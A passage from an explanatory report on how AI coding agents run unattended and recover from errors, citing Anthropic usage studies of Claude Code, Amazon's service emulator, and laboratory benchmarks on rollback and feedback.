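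Amazon's newest example is much larger. In November 2026 the company released a local imitation of more than 200 of its cloud services for developers and their agents to use in testing. According to Sivasubramanian's *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code* (2026), agents wrote and tested all of it. Amazon also published scores for how closely the emulator matches the real services and a list of its limits, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026). The scores give outsiders something specific to check, which Cursor's first announcement did not.

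### How long agents run unattended

Usage data include ordinary sessions that otherwise go unreported. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures turns in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat. Runs that last for days are therefore extremely unusual, at least in interactive use.

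Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted rose with experience from 5% to about 9%. Users made about a third of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

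People correct agents more often than they interrupt them, because a user who sees a mistake during a 45-second turn can wait and put the correction in the next message. The agent also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring recovery. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In these sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A language model checked each session for signs of trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. It counted a session as a "verified success" only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

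| User's expertise in the task | Verified success, all sessions | Verified success after trouble | At least partial success after trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 4% | 60% |
| Expert | about 30% | 15% | about 80% |

These figures measure how well a person and an agent recover together. The large difference between novices and experts suggests that much of the recovery depends on the person, who may recognise a wrong result or know where to look for its cause. But the model rated expertise from the same sessions, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. Verified success also excludes sessions in which users got what they wanted and left without saying so, which may explain why the rates are so low.

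The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Most long unattended runs would fall into this category, so even the largest set of usage data provides little evidence about how agents recover when no one is monitoring them.

### Field and laboratory evidence

Field reports and experiments agree most clearly that feedback helps. Test results greatly helped the agents in *LongCLI-Bench*, and Rahman and colleagues credit tests for the high recovery rate in their software runs. In the compiler project, the model and the goal stayed the same, but the agents made progress on the kernel only after Carlini's GCC test began to show which files were at fault. The new test also let them work on different bugs at the same time, so better feedback was not the only change.

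Extra time doesn't seem to be a substitute for feedback. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a laboratory study of agents that operate computers, found that most agents recovered less often when they had more steps to recover in. The compiler and browser agents had weeks of computing time, but they also had tests, standards or a working program to compare against. There was no evidence of quality beyond what that feedback covered, as Lattner found with programs outside the compiler's tests.

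The checkpoint tool AgentRewind worked well in the laboratory, but only one of the 15 public reports on rollback describes a full recovery. The difference may arise because AgentRewind restores a workspace that only the agent has changed. On a real computer, the user and other agents may be editing the same files, and restoring an earlier version can delete their work. Experiments could test this explanation by having a simulated colleague edit the files during a run.

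The recovery rates can't be compared because each is a share of something different. The rate in *UndoBench* is a share of injected faults, on tasks the agents could otherwise do. The 15% in Hapuarachchi's study is a share of public reports, and the 15% for Claude Code's expert users is a share of troubled sessions in which a person was helping. Developers could produce a comparable figure by recording every resume and rollback, including the ones that work, and checking whether the agent then completed the task. Hapuarachchi found that product developers seldom publish such measurements.
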